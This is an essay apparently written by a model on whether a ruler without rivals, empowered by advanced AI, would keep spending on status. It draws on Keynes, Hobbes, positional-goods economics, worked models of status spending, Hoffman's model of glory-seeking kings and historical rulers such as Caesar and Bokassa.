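# Status and Positional Desires in a Ruler Without Rivals

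## The question, and what counts as status

Status is how highly others regard a person compared with other people. Someone can want food, warmth or a cure for an illness without comparing themselves with anyone, but status requires at least two people, one ranked above the other. For that reason, economists and philosophers have long set the desire for status apart as one that growing wealth might never satisfy.

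In an extreme version of the problem, one person, or a small group acting as one, comes to control almost everything: the land, the factories, the weapons, and whatever is within reach beyond Earth. No state, company or family can contest this control, and nobody else's wealth comes near the ruler's. Other people still exist, as subjects. Past kings needed soldiers and farmers and had to keep enough of them willing, but advanced AI could remove that need. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will aim at what is good, describes a world in which human labour has lost its economic value and the people who decide society's direction are millions or even billions of times richer than anyone who does so today.

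In such a world, the ruler's wants determine where nearly all resources go. Many selfish wants are quickly satisfied, since one person can eat only so much and sleep in only one bed. If all of them were, most resources would be left for other ends, so some writers hope that abundance will free wealth for altruism. Status is the usual exception. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* lists satiable desires, which a finite amount of resources can satisfy fully or almost fully, among the reasons to expect less conflict in an age of plenty. It then names relative status as a limit that vast resources soften only to some degree. Forethought lists wants that might never level off: owning more galaxies as collector's items, seeing more shrines to one's own image, and having more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival. Only the last of these requires a rival. A ruler without one could lose that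 want and keep the other two, so the term "status" is too broad for this problem.

### Keynes's two classes of needs

John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known statement of the worry in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during the Depression, he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and that the struggle for subsistence would then be over, or nearly so. To answer the objection that people always want more, he divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of others, but feel relative needs only if satisfying those needs lifts them above others and makes them feel superior. Keynes thought absolute needs might soon be satisfied well enough that people would prefer to spend their energies on something other than economic gain. He conceded that relative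 needs may be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they."

That reason applies only while the general level is rising. Someone who feels superior only when living twice as well as the neighbours needs 200 if the neighbours have 100. If everyone becomes eight times richer, Keynes's upper figure, the neighbours have 800 and this person has the 1,600 now needed, but feels exactly as superior as before. More growth would change nothing, and no income meets the need for good, because the neighbours' level keeps rising. If the neighbours stay at 100, however, 200 is enough forever, and Keynes gives no reason to think the person would keep wanting more.

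A ruler without rivals may be in that position. If the general level is whatever the subjects have, then the ruler sets it. If the level doesn't rise, the need doesn't grow. The subjects can grow richer only with the ruler's permission, and the ruler can probably stay ahead of them. So Keynes's argument shows only that relative needs are insatiable if other people keep raising the level. Someone who still expects the ruler's desire to be insatiable could argue that it might not be relative in the first place, or that the ruler's comparison group might include more than the subjects. The comparison group is the people, living, dead or imagined, against whom the ruler measures their own standing.

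Later in the same essay, Keynes described a desire of the latter kind, the love of money "as a possession" rather than as a means to the enjoyments of life. He called it a morbidity fit for specialists in mental disease, and expected some people to go on blindly pursuing wealth even after the economic problem was solved. He tied this to "purposiveness", a habit of mind that pushes a person's interest in their own acts ever further into the future. In his example, the purposive man loves not his cat but the cat's kittens, and really only the kittens' kittens, and hopes in this way to win a sort of immortality for what he does. This desire fits neither of the two classes well, since it does not depend on feeling superior to others and yet does not run out.

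Skidelsky makes a related objection in *Keynes's Mistake*, which is that Keynes used "needs" and "wants" interchangeably. Needs, the objective requirements of a comfortable life, are finite, while wants are purely psychological and can expand without limit. The record since 1930 seems to support this. Incomes per head in the rich countries rose fourfold in seventy years, roughly as Keynes expected, but the working week fell only from about fifty hours to forty, when it should have been well on its way to fifteen. Skidelsky considers several explanations, including that people enjoy work, that employers leave them little choice, that they grow bored with what they have, and that they compete for things not everyone can have. These figures may tell us little about a lone ruler, because everyone in them also had neighbours who were getting richer, so we cannot use them to separate an unlimited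 appetite for things from an effort to keep up.

### Goods that confer rank and goods in fixed supply

Economists now discuss much of this under the heading of positional goods, a term the economist Fred Hirsch coined in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Hirsch never defined it precisely, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition from the book: positional goods are scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. This covers goods that are scarce for different reasons. An Old Master or a stretch of coast is scarce because nobody can make more of it, and its owner may enjoy it without caring whether others have one. A quiet suburb is scarce because crowding spoils it. A status symbol is scarce because people value it for its scarcity, so making more of it destroys its appeal. One object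 can be scarce in more than one way, and a rare painting often serves as a status symbol because it is rare.

Later writers tied the term more closely to comparison. Tyssedal reports that the economist Robert Frank defines a positional good as one whose value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others in its category. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift define it as one whose value to its holders depends on their place in its distribution. The ruler's case calls for a similar definition, in which a good is positional if its worth to its owner depends on how much of it others have. An Old Master that its owner loves for the colours is then fixed in supply but not positional.

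The economist Vatiero, in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, goes further and sets aside goods whose supply is merely fixed, treating them as cases of ordinary scarcity. Tyssedal objects to neglecting these goods, because people who care nothing for status will still bid against one another when two houses come up for sale in a popular neighbourhood. Once the ruler owns the coast, there is no one left to bid against, and a love of coastline cannot absorb more resources than it takes to buy and maintain the coastline that exists. Some of what looks like status spending among today's rich may be this kind of bidding, in which case it would stop if the other bidders disappeared, whether or not anyone's desire for status changed.

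Vatiero uses a two-person example to distinguish goods that confer rank from other goods. If *X* is the total amount of a private good, the two people's shares add up to it, so *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *X*. Each person consumes the whole of a public good such as national defence, so *x*₁ = *x*₂ = *X*. With a pure positional good, one person's superiority is the other's inferiority, so *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0, although the costs of competing for it do not cancel out. In the medieval Tuscan town of San Gimignano, leading families built about eighty towers to show their power and wealth, not to live in. Shared walls would have been cheaper, but the builders left a brick-sized gap between towers. Vatiero argues that this kept towers too expensive for families who could not pay for a whole one.

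Vatiero also uses the case of Robinson Crusoe, who has no positional goods while alone on the island and starts spending time and energy on power and status once Friday arrives. The ruler's situation differs from both, because other people are present, perhaps billions of them, but the contest for status is over. The definition of a positional good does not settle whether status still takes time and energy once the contest is won. Hirsch's pessimism does not settle it either. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch held that no amount of growth can satiate the desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership, but that is a claim about whole populations. Growth cannot put everyone on top because, in a phrase of Karl Polanyi's that Vatiero quotes, there is "no standing room at the top of the pyramid". One person can still stand there, and Hirsch's claim does not imply that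 this person's desires remain unsatisfied.

### Prestige and dominance

Vatiero points out that a positional good works only if most people agree that it confers standing, so at least part of what the ruler wants depends on other people. They may grant status freely because they admire someone, which is called prestige, or concede it out of fear, which is called dominance. The distinction in this form comes from *The evolution of prestige* (2001), in which the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White contrast "freely conferred deference" with force or the threat of it. They trace prestige to learning, because people did well by copying the most successful members of their group and used flattery and deference to get near enough to copy them closely.

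Dominance works through the power to harm others or withhold benefits. In *Dominance in Humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich say that people approach the prestigious and avoid the dominant. They disagree with researchers who hold that coercion plays little or no part in human status, partly because infants of six to ten months already use cues such as body size to predict who will give way to whom. In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) still treat prestige and dominance as two routes to status, and apply this account to social networks in rural Colombia.

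One person can hold both kinds of status. An admired leader attracts a coalition, which gives the leader the means to punish the disloyal. This makes motives and reactions hard to read in a ruler's case, because a bow may express admiration, fear or both.

The ruler has dominance by assumption. In most human groups, subordinates limit dominance through what Zeng and colleagues call leverage, which they have when they can leave or when they supply something that nobody can compel. A ruler who needs no one's labour and whose territory leaves people nowhere else to go escapes most of this leverage. But total control does not automatically bring prestige, because prestige is by definition admiration that people give freely, and force can produce only the gestures of admiration.

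### Power for safety and power for glory

People may seek power to be safe, and not because they want to be admired or feared for its own sake. In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; diffidence, or distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. He argues that when two people want something they cannot both have, each knows the other may strike, so it is reasonable to strike first and to keep mastering others until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. He adds that some people also enjoy contemplating their own power in conquest and conquer more than their security requires. This forces even modest people to expand, because those who only defend themselves will not last. When a conqueror has rivals, then, we can tell little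 about their motive from conquest alone.

Another chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, contains Hobbes's famous line about a "restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He explains that people seek more power because they cannot secure what they already have without it, and not always because they hope for a more intense delight or are discontented with moderate power. This fits the definition that opens the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, where Hobbes defines a person's power as their present means to some future apparent good. If people want power as a means to safety, their desire for it has a stopping point, and a ruler without rivals has nearly reached it. But Hobbes also held that the weakest can kill the strongest by secret plotting or by alliance, and subjects can still plot after the last peer is gone.

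Hobbes wrote that once kings have secured their power at home by laws and abroad by wars, they develop a new desire. Some want fame from new conquest, others want ease and sensual pleasure, and others want to be admired for their excellence in some art. These desires would make very different demands on a ruler's resources. Ease requires few, while conquest requires someone left to conquer and admiration requires an audience. Hobbes does not estimate how many kings develop each desire.

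Hobbes's *De Cive* and *Leviathan* differ on how fundamental the desire for glory is. In *De Cive*, Hobbes claims that every pleasure of the mind either is glory or refers to it in the end, and that glory, like honour, is worth nothing if everyone has it. In *Leviathan*, glory is one of three causes of quarrel, although Hobbes still writes that man's joy "consists in comparing himself with other men". If the view in *De Cive* is right, few secure rulers would settle for a life of ease, though comparing themselves with subjects who have almost nothing might satisfy them.

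### Four motives behind one monument

Three centuries after Hobbes, Russell (1950) used his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, to name four desires that keep people active when hunger no longer does: acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power. He gave the example of the Prussian general Blücher, who saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814 and thought him a fool for running after Moscow when he had all this. Russell held that only omnipotence could completely satisfy the love of power, which means that for almost everyone it is never satisfied. It is less clear whether this is true of the ruler imagined here, who comes close to omnipotence.

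A slightly different list suits the ruler better, because securing power is different from loving it. Suppose the ruler orders a tower taller than any yet built. The ruler could have at least four motives.

1. The ruler wants to outrank peers. The tower has to be this tall because somebody else's is nearly as tall.
2. The ruler wants admiration. The tower needs onlookers whose opinion the ruler values, and they need not be peers.
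3. The ruler wants to secure their rule. The tower is then a costly signal, a display that people believe because those without the advertised strength could not afford it, and it is useful for as long as somebody might rebel.
4. The ruler wants more for its own sake, as Keynes's lover of money does. It is one more tower, and nobody else's opinion or possessions come into it.

The finished tower looks the same whichever motive is behind it, and a real ruler probably has several of these motives at once. But the motives lead to different behavior once the ruler has no peers. The wish to outrank peers has no one left to apply to, unless the ruler finds a substitute. The wish for admiration continues if there is still an audience. Spending on security should fall to the amount needed to deter subjects. The wish to have more for its own sake has no reason to change.

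How long a desire lasts is also a separate question from how much of a person's resources it takes. Hunger comes back every day for a lifetime, yet a rich person spends only a sliver of their income on food. A wish for admiration could likewise last as long as the ruler does and never take more than a fixed, modest amount. A desire can also fade and still have been ruinous, if the ruler committed a large part of the available resources to monuments before losing interest. Evidence that powerful people never stop caring about their standing therefore helps show whether the desire persists, but not what share of a very large fortune it would take.

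## What models of relative standing predict when peers disappear

Of the four motives behind the ruler's tower, only the wish to outrank peers ought to stop when the peers are gone. Whether it does depends on what the ruler wanted from outranking them. Being first, being far ahead and having many times more than the next person look much alike while a rival is close behind, but they differ once the rival drops out. The difference matters for theory in general. *Ordinal vs cardinal status* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2008) shows that two well-known results about status, one derived from people's rank and the other from the size of the gaps between them, each fail to hold when the other measure is used.

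### One rival, who then disappears

Suppose the ruler has an income of 100. The ruler spends *x* on display, such as palaces and monuments, and the remaining 100 − *x* on everything else. A rival initially spends *m* = 40 on display. Then the rival disappears and *m* drops to 0.

Under a rank preference, the ruler cares only about their place in the order. Spending one coin more than 40 makes the ruler first, and a second coin adds nothing. If the ruler's satisfaction from everything else is the natural logarithm of what they spend on it, a standard way to model diminishing returns, then giving up 40 coins lowers that satisfaction by ln 100 − ln 60, or about 0.51. The ruler will pay if being first is worth more than that. Once *m* is 0, a single coin is enough, even if the ruler wants to be first as badly as before.

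Under a difference preference, the ruler cares about the size of the lead, *x* − *m*, and chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

ln(100 − *x*) + 0.25 ln(*x* − *m*)

The 0.25 is the weight the ruler gives the lead relative to everything else. At the best *x*, one more coin would bring the same satisfaction in either use, so 1/(100 − *x*) = 0.25/(*x* − *m*), which gives *x* = 20 + 0.8*m*. The ruler therefore spends 52 when the rival spends 40, and 20 once the rival is gone. The lead grows from 12 to 20, although the ruler spends less than half as much on it.

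Under a ratio preference, the ruler cares how many times larger their display is than the rival's:

ln(100 − *x*) + 0.25 ln(*x*/*m*)

Because ln(*x*/*m*) equals ln *x* − ln *m* and the ruler cannot change ln *m*, the best *x* is 20 whether the rival spends 40, 4 or 0.04. This ruler is less satisfied when the rival spends lavishly, but has no reason to spend more in response, or to spend less if the rival declines.

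| The ruler cares about | Best display if the rival spends 40 | Best display if the rival spends 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | just over 40 | almost nothing |
| Difference | 52 | 20 |
| Ratio | 20 | no answer at exactly 0; 20 at any amount above it |

When the rival's display *m* is exactly zero, the ratio formula divides by zero. Any display is then infinitely many times the rival's, so the formula no longer ranks a display of 20 above a display of 1. One could say that the best display is still 20, since it is 20 at every positive *m*, however small. One could also say that a ruler with infinitely more than the rival gains nothing by spending more than one coin. The formula doesn't determine which answer is right. A possible repair is to assume that everyone has some standing *k* before spending anything, so that the ratio becomes (*x* + *k*)/(*m* + *k*). The best *x* is then 20 − 0.8*k*,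 whatever the rival spends. That is 12 if *k* is 10, and nothing if *k* is 25 or more. So a ruler with a ratio preference might keep up their display or give it up, depending on how much standing comes with the position itself.

In the difference case, the ruler still spends 20 on display when *m* is 0, but the formula becomes ln(100 − *x*) + 0.25 ln *x*, which no longer contains a comparison. An economist could use the same formula to describe a plain liking for grand buildings in someone who had never met another person. Using it to argue that relative desires outlive the ruler's peers is circular, because it assumes that a lead over nobody is still worth having. The formula also makes the ruler spend a fifth of *any* income on display, whether 100 or 100 trillion. That fixed share comes from the logarithms, and another curve with diminishing returns could give a share that shrinks towards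 zero as income grows.

### Peers who spend nothing, and no peers at all

Setting *m* to 0 describes a rival who exists but spends nothing. A ruler without peers might still compare themselves with subjects who have no palaces, which fits this description, or might regard nobody as comparable. The ruler's spending can differ between these two cases.

Bramoullé and Ghiglino (2024), in *Status Consumption in Networks*, use a more general version of the difference preference, in which people enjoy the status good for itself and also care how their spending on it compares with the average in their comparison group. In the simplest case, where being ahead pleases as much as being behind hurts, and with the price of the good set at 1, a person's best spending on it is

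(1 − *σ*)*w* + *σ* · *α*/(1 + *α*) · *ȳ*

Here *w* is income, *σ* is the weight on ordinary goods, *α* is the strength of the comparison, and *ȳ* is the group's average spending. With an income of 100 and *σ* at 0.8, the ruler spends 20 plus a fraction of *ȳ*. If *α* is very large, so that only the gap matters, the fraction approaches 0.8 and the result matches the worked example. If *α* is 1, the ruler spends 36 when a rival spends 40, and 20 when the rival spends nothing. The rival's exit changes the ruler's spending less when the ruler values palaces more for their own sake.

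The model assumes that everyone has a comparison group, so it does not cover a ruler who has none. The natural extension is to set *α* to 0, which leaves spending at 20 because a person in this model would buy some of the status good even in isolation. By contrast, the worked example gives people no reason to buy the good except comparison. If its comparison term drops out, only ln(100 − *x*) is left, and the ruler spends nothing. A ruler with this pure difference preference would therefore spend a fifth of their income to be ahead of subjects who display nothing, but would stop spending if they no longer compared themselves with those subjects. It is hard to predict whether a real ruler would keep spending or stop, and they may also compare themselves with the dead.

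Bramoullé and Ghiglino's full model gives more weight to falling behind than to getting ahead, as much of the empirical work suggests people do. Losing a rival therefore has less effect on someone who was already ahead. If the rival spends only 10, and the ruler's pleasure in being ahead has a strength of 0.1 in place of *α*, the ruler spends about 20.7 before the rival disappears and 20 afterward. In this model people respond to others mostly out of envy, and the ruler had nobody to envy even before the last peer disappeared.

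The prediction is much worse if the ruler is a small group whose members compare themselves with one another. If two people share the income of 100 equally and *α* stays at 1, each spends about 16.7 out of 50, a third of their income, instead of the 10 they would spend if neither compared themselves with the other. If they care only about the gap, each one's best spending is 10 plus 0.8 of what the other spends, so they keep raising their spending until each spends the whole 50, even though they cannot both be ahead. How much status matters to a ruling group therefore depends heavily on whether it acts as one person. A junta or a family with a shared monopoly on power might have a severe status problem without any outside rival.

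### Why nearly everyone overspends in a status game

A real rival would respond to what the ruler spends. In *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, Hopkins and Kornienko (2004) model a society in which everyone responds to everyone else. People divide their income between a visible good and everything else, and their status is their rank in spending on the visible good. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing only their own spending, everyone spends more on the visible good than is efficient.

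The poorest person will come last anyway, so they may as well spend what they would have without any thought of status. The person just above has to spend enough that the poorest would not find it worth copying them. The next has to discourage that person in turn, and so on up the scale. Truyts (2008), in *Social Status in Economic Theory*, explains that in a closely related model everyone invests just enough to keep off the people below, so everyone except the poorest spends more than they would like. Their ranks then match their incomes, as they would have if everyone had spent a fraction as much. Truyts calls this a prisoners' dilemma with many players. A person can gain a place by spending if others hold back, but has to spend just to keep their place if others do the same.

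Hopkins and Kornienko find that in a richer society, almost everyone spends more on conspicuous consumption and people at each level of income are less satisfied. In the working paper that preceded the article, Hopkins and Kornienko (2002) also find that people spend a larger proportion of their income on the status good. *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, by the same two economists, shows that raising the incomes of the poorest makes them better off but increases competition above them. People in the middle can then end up worse off even if their own incomes have risen.

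A ruler's enormous wealth need not lead to enormous spending on rank, because the equilibrium depends on there being somebody just below. Models of this kind spread incomes along an unbroken range, so everyone but the poorest has a near neighbour who could almost afford to imitate them. The ruler has no such neighbour, since the gap between the ruler's income and the richest subject's is nearly as large as the economy's total income. If the richest subject's entire income is 1 and the ruler would spend 20 on fine things anyway, no subject can copy the ruler, and the ruler need not spend more for the sake of rank. The spending that Hopkins and Kornienko call inefficient disappears, while the spending that the ruler enjoys for its own sake remains.

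If nobody else spends anything, a ruler with no taste for fine things has no reason to spend more than one coin. In the formula that Truyts reports, status is *γF*(*x*) + (1 − *γ*)*F*⁻(*x*) + *S*₀. *F*(*x*) is the share of people who spend *x* or less, *F*⁻(*x*) is the share who spend strictly less, *γ* is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and *S*₀ is the status that people have without spending anything. A ruler who also spends nothing ties with everyone and has a status of *γ* + *S*₀. Spending one coin makes both shares practically 1 and raises the ruler's status to 1 + *S*₀, the most that anyone can have.

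The person at the top has more to gain when people care about the size of the gaps between them. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, works out the equilibrium when people care about the distance between their own visible spending and other people's, with separate weights for being below others and being above them. Being below others always hurts. If people care only about those above them, everyone overspends except the richest person, who has nobody above them and spends what they would with no concern for status. If people also take pride in being above others, the richest person overspends too. If being far above others makes people feel guilty, the richest person spends less than they otherwise would. Three rulers with identical resources and subjects could therefore spend different amounts, depending on how they feel about people who have less.

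Even for the proud ruler, the size of the effect depends on details that nobody has measured in such a person. In one of Hopkins's examples, people compare themselves with the average and would spend half their income on the visible good if they did not care about status. With an income of 100 and a comparison weight of 0.5, a person spends about 57 on that good when average spending is 40, but 50 when average spending is 0. In another example, satisfaction from status adds to satisfaction from goods, and other people's spending has no effect on how much anyone buys. Pride raises the richest person's spending by a fixed amount, which stays the same even if the others cut their spending to nothing.

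### What people do when they can buy rank

Much of the evidence that people care about relative standing doesn't show whether they care about rank, difference or ratio. In a survey by Solnick and Hemenway that Truyts describes, people chose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. In some versions that asked about attractiveness or intelligence instead of income, up to 80 percent preferred to have less in absolute terms but more than others. But someone who chooses the $50,000 ranks first, earns $25,000 more than others and earns twice as much as they do, so the choice fits all three preferences equally well.

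Charitable giving looks more like rank. Truyts reports work by Glazer and Konrad on institutions that publish donors' names in bands, such as $501 to $1,000. The average gift in each band is very close to the minimum, as though donors give just enough to get the label. This is only partly reassuring about the ruler, because the institution sets the bands and they do not move when other donors leave. A ruler who wanted a title with a fixed price would keep paying that price, but no more.

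The most direct comparison comes from a laboratory experiment, *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), which put 224 people at the University of Essex into fixed groups of four. In each of fifteen rounds, they earned tokens worth 50 pence by dragging sliders to the middle of a screen, and could then spend tokens on decals, which were digital pictures of the laboratory's logo. The decals had no cash value and vanished at the end of the round. Buyers got only a place in a display comparing the group's purchases. In half the sessions, the display showed who had bought what, under invented usernames. In the other half, people could see where they stood but not who the others were.

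In an average round among the first ten, almost two thirds of the participants bought no decals, which suggests that the desire for rank is not universal. In the last five rounds, everyone saw what the others had bought and could revise their own purchase. The share of buyers roughly doubled as soon as these rounds began, before anyone had revised a purchase. Those who bought decals tended to spend about one token more for each extra token that their peers spent on average.

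A preference for rank alone predicted purchases poorly. People who want only a particular place should buy exactly one decal more than the next person down, but only about a third of the purchases that could be checked fitted this. Letting people revise their purchases did not improve the fit, as they increased the surplus 28 times and reduced it 20 times. In the model that fitted best, people compare themselves with each member of the group separately, envy is stronger than pride, and both grow less sensitive as the gap gets larger. Hopkins mentions an earlier test, by Brown and others, in which a mixture of rank and distance did better than either alone.

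So the ruler's display would probably not fall all the way to a single coin. But the same experiment gives some reason to doubt the fixed fifth in the worked example. Among people who bought decals but didn't spend everything, earnings made almost no difference to how much they spent. In the family of models that Freer and colleagues favour, a person whose peers all spend nothing would buy nothing if their pride is weak, and otherwise would buy the same quantity whatever their income. Under that formula, a ruler a billion times richer would build the same tower. This extrapolates a long way from people who took home £31.50 at most and who each had three peers in view. Freer and colleagues leave the case without visible peers to future work.

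Groups whose members could identify one another also kept up their spending better in the later of the first ten rounds, though the overall gap between the two kinds of session, about one token, was too small to be statistically reliable. To the extent that people spend to be seen, they want admiration, and losing their peers need not end that desire.

### Kings who fight for glory

The economic historian Philip Hoffman has modelled a much more expensive rivalry than the one over decals, among people who resemble the ruler more closely than students or consumers do. His *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* asks why Europeans came to dominate gunpowder weapons that the Chinese had invented. Hoffman points out that competition between states, historians' usual explanation, also existed elsewhere. He argues that western Europe differed because its kings fought a winner-take-all tournament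 and conditions led them to spend heavily on it for centuries.

In the model, two kings each decide whether to compete for a prize worth *P*, which can include territory, the triumph of a religion, and glory. A king who enters pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and the taxes to support it. He then chooses his military effort, and his chance of winning is his share of the two kings' total effort. Each unit of effort has a political cost, *c*₁ for one king and *c*₂ for the other, and a king's cost is high if his elites or subjects can resist him. If just one king enters, he takes the prize and pays only *b*.

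If both fight, the first king's best effort is *Pc*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² and the second's is *Pc*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)². Let the second be the weaker king, with the higher political cost. After subtracting what he spends, he can expect *P*(*c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂))² − *b*. He will enter only if this is not negative, so there is a war only if

*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)²

With a prize of 100, a fixed cost of 10 and political costs of 1 each, the right-hand side is 40, which is less than the prize, so the kings fight. Each spends 25 on the war and has an even chance of winning, so he expects a net gain of 50 − 25 − 10 = 15. Together, the kings use up 70 competing for the prize. If the weaker king's political cost rises to 3, the right-hand side becomes 160, which is more than the prize, so he stays out. The stronger king then collects 100 and bears only the fixed cost of 10.

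Spending falls suddenly as the weaker king's cost rises. If that cost is 2, the right-hand side is 90 and the war still happens, with each king bearing a cost of about 22. Somewhere between 2 and 3, spending drops to zero. A contest for glory between unequal powers could therefore stay almost as costly as one between equals until the weaker side gives up.

For a ruler who needs nobody's consent, the political cost of war is close to zero. If the cost per unit of effort fell from 1 to 0.1 for both kings, each would put 250 units into the war instead of 25, at the same total political cost. Hoffman's model therefore implies that two absolute rulers would waste far more on glory than two constrained ones, but that one absolute ruler without a rival would waste very little.

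Hoffman later expanded the argument into a book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, with data on taxes, war and weapons. In a review, Eloranta (2016) finds the evidence impressive on the whole. European rulers raised much more revenue per head than China's rulers did, and spent most of it on war and very little on palaces. This spending kept raising productivity in weapons making. Eloranta notes that the absence of a hegemon, a power too strong for anyone to challenge, is crucial to the argument. In China, taxes were low, navies got little money, and spending on gunpowder weapons was never consistently high. Japan comes closest to an experiment, because its warlords took up firearms quickly while they were fighting one another in the sixteenth century, but improvement largely stopped after the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country and ended the tournament.

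This is what the model predicts for a victor without rivals, but the Chinese case has another possible explanation. Turchin, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a blog post about the book, agrees that Chinese guns improved when the country was divided and stagnated under each new unifying dynasty. He attributes the stagnation to the remaining enemy, steppe horsemen, against whom guns were not much use. On that reading, the emperors had not lost interest in military strength. Eloranta thinks Hoffman gives too little weight to how states financed their wars, since cheap loans from domestic merchants gave the Dutch and the British a large advantage. Neither point shows that the model's logic is wrong, but both make it harder to infer from a decline in weapons that rulers wanted glory less.

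Turchin objects more strongly to the role the argument gives to glory. Hoffman holds that European rulers were brought up to see glory as a main reason for war, and that this helps explain why they fought so much. Turchin doesn't believe that they were unusual, and asks whether Alexander, Caesar, Chinggis Khan, Timur or the Japanese unifier Toyotomi Hideyoshi glorified war any less than Louis XIV did. A list of famous conquerors is weak evidence about rulers in general, and Turchin seems to recognise this, since he calls for a comparative study of sources in non-European languages. He also thinks the premise is unnecessary, because when war is intense enough to destroy whole societies, the survivors are the ones that glorify it. Between 1450 and 1914, the number of independent states in Europe fell from more than 500 to around 30.

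If Turchin is right, Hoffman's explanation of Europe's rise is weaker, but the model may apply to more rulers than Hoffman thought. The love of glory would be common among people who win long and violent contests, so someone who came to control everything by winning one would be more likely than most people to have it. Nothing would select for this desire any longer, but this kind of selection works on societies over centuries, so its end would not change what the winner wants.

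Hoffman remarks that glory vanishes if there is no fighting, and what that person would do next depends on this. The remark does not fit easily with the model, in which a king whose rival stays at home collects the whole prize. Suppose that some part of the 100 is glory, and that an unopposed king forfeits that part. If glory makes up 40 of the 100, he gets 60, a net gain of 50 after his 10, and is better off unopposed than fighting an equal, which would bring him a net gain of 15. If it makes up 80, his net gain when unopposed is only 10, so he would rather fight the equal. He prefers the fight whenever glory is more than three quarters of the prize. A weaker opponent who is still willing to fight suits him even better. Against a king whose political cost is 2, he expects a net gain of about 34, so he would rather fight than win by default if glory is more than about 56 of the 100.

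A ruler who already holds everything has no territory left to win, so glory would be the only prize. In the model, fighting an equal is then worthwhile whenever the glory is worth more than four times the fixed cost, because resting brings nothing. Hobbes described kings who, once secure, turned to new conquests for fame. Hideyoshi finished unifying Japan in 1590, and in 1592 he sent an army into Korea, aiming to go on and conquer China. He may have wanted to keep restless warriors busy as much as he wanted glory, but either way he kept spending on war after the contest at home had ended.

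Hideyoshi had neighbours to attack, but a ruler without rivals would have to make opponents out of subjects, by arming them or by letting a province become independent. In Hoffman's tournament, a defeated king loses only what he spent on it, so the model omits the risk that an opponent the ruler created could take everything the ruler has. That risk is a strong reason to keep the opponents weak, or to settle for games and staged campaigns, which would use up very little of what the ruler owns. Hoffman's model also gives the prize the same value whoever the loser is, so it can't predict whether a victory that was never in doubt would still feel like glory.

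## Comparison with the dead, the imagined and one's own past

A ruler who misses having opponents but does not dare to arm a real one could compete with the dead, as ambitious people have long done, or with an imagined rival or their own earlier achievements. If any of these replaced living peers in the comparison group, the ruler would still want to outrank somebody after the last peer was gone. How much the ruler would then spend depends largely on whether the new standard stays fixed once they have beaten it.

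### Dead predecessors

Ancient writers told several versions of a story in which Julius Caesar compares himself with Alexander the Great, who had conquered the Persian Empire more than 250 years earlier. In Plutarch's *Life of Caesar*, Caesar reads about Alexander while in Spain, sits lost in thought and then bursts into tears. He tells his friends that Alexander, at his age, was already king of many peoples, while he himself has had no brilliant success. In Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar*, he sighs at a statue of Alexander in a temple at Gades (modern Cádiz) and immediately asks to leave his post to look for greater opportunities in Rome. In Plutarch's *Regum et imperatorum apophthegmata*, a collection of rulers' sayings, he weeps because by Caesar's age Alexander had already defeated the Persian king Darius.

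Nobody can check what Caesar felt, and the versions differ on what made him weep. Plutarch says in his introduction to the lives of Alexander and Caesar that he is not writing histories, and that a phrase or a jest often reveals more of a person's character than a battle in which thousands die. The stories are therefore better evidence of how Greeks and Romans understood ambition than of anything Caesar did. Their readers apparently found it believable that a man with many living rivals would weep over how he compared with Alexander.

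All three versions compare the two men at the same age, which makes the record unusually hard to beat. Once Caesar was older than Alexander had been, he could still hope to conquer more, but he could no longer do it as young. Someone who gains control of the world at sixty owns far more than Alexander did and still loses by this measure. The comparison may hurt, but it gives the ruler no reason to spend anything, because spending can't change the result.

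Just before describing Caesar's tears over Alexander, Plutarch tells of Caesar passing a miserable village in the Alps. His companions joke about whether people compete for office there too, and Caesar replies that he would rather be first in the village than second in Rome. A sole ruler of the world who wanted only to be first among the living would have what he wanted. But even the first man in the village could read about Alexander and compare himself with him, so being first among the living might not be enough for him.

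Competing with a dead rival usually costs a ruler less than competing with a living one. In Bramoullé and Ghiglino's model, a predecessor whose palaces cost 40 would raise the ruler's spending on palaces from 20 to 36, and a living rival with the same palaces would have the same effect. But the predecessor cannot respond by building more, and does not get richer when the ruler does. If the ruler's income rises from 100 to 10,000, they would spend 2,000 on palaces without any comparison, and still only 16 more because of the predecessor.

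A ruler who has beaten one dead king's record can try to beat another king's, or a different kind of record. This could go on for some time, but there are only so many dead record-holders, and nearly all of them had far poorer economies to draw on. Rulers also leave some records unchallenged. Most Egyptian kings after Khufu, for example, built smaller pyramids than his.

Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who took power in the Central African Republic at the end of 1965, is a modern example of a ruler who measured himself against the dead. On 4 December 1977 he crowned himself emperor, as Napoleon had done. In an interview that HuffPost published, the American diplomat Quainton recalled that Bokassa had invited the Pope to crown him, again following Napoleon, and had asked the Greek ambassador about the court of the last Byzantine emperor.

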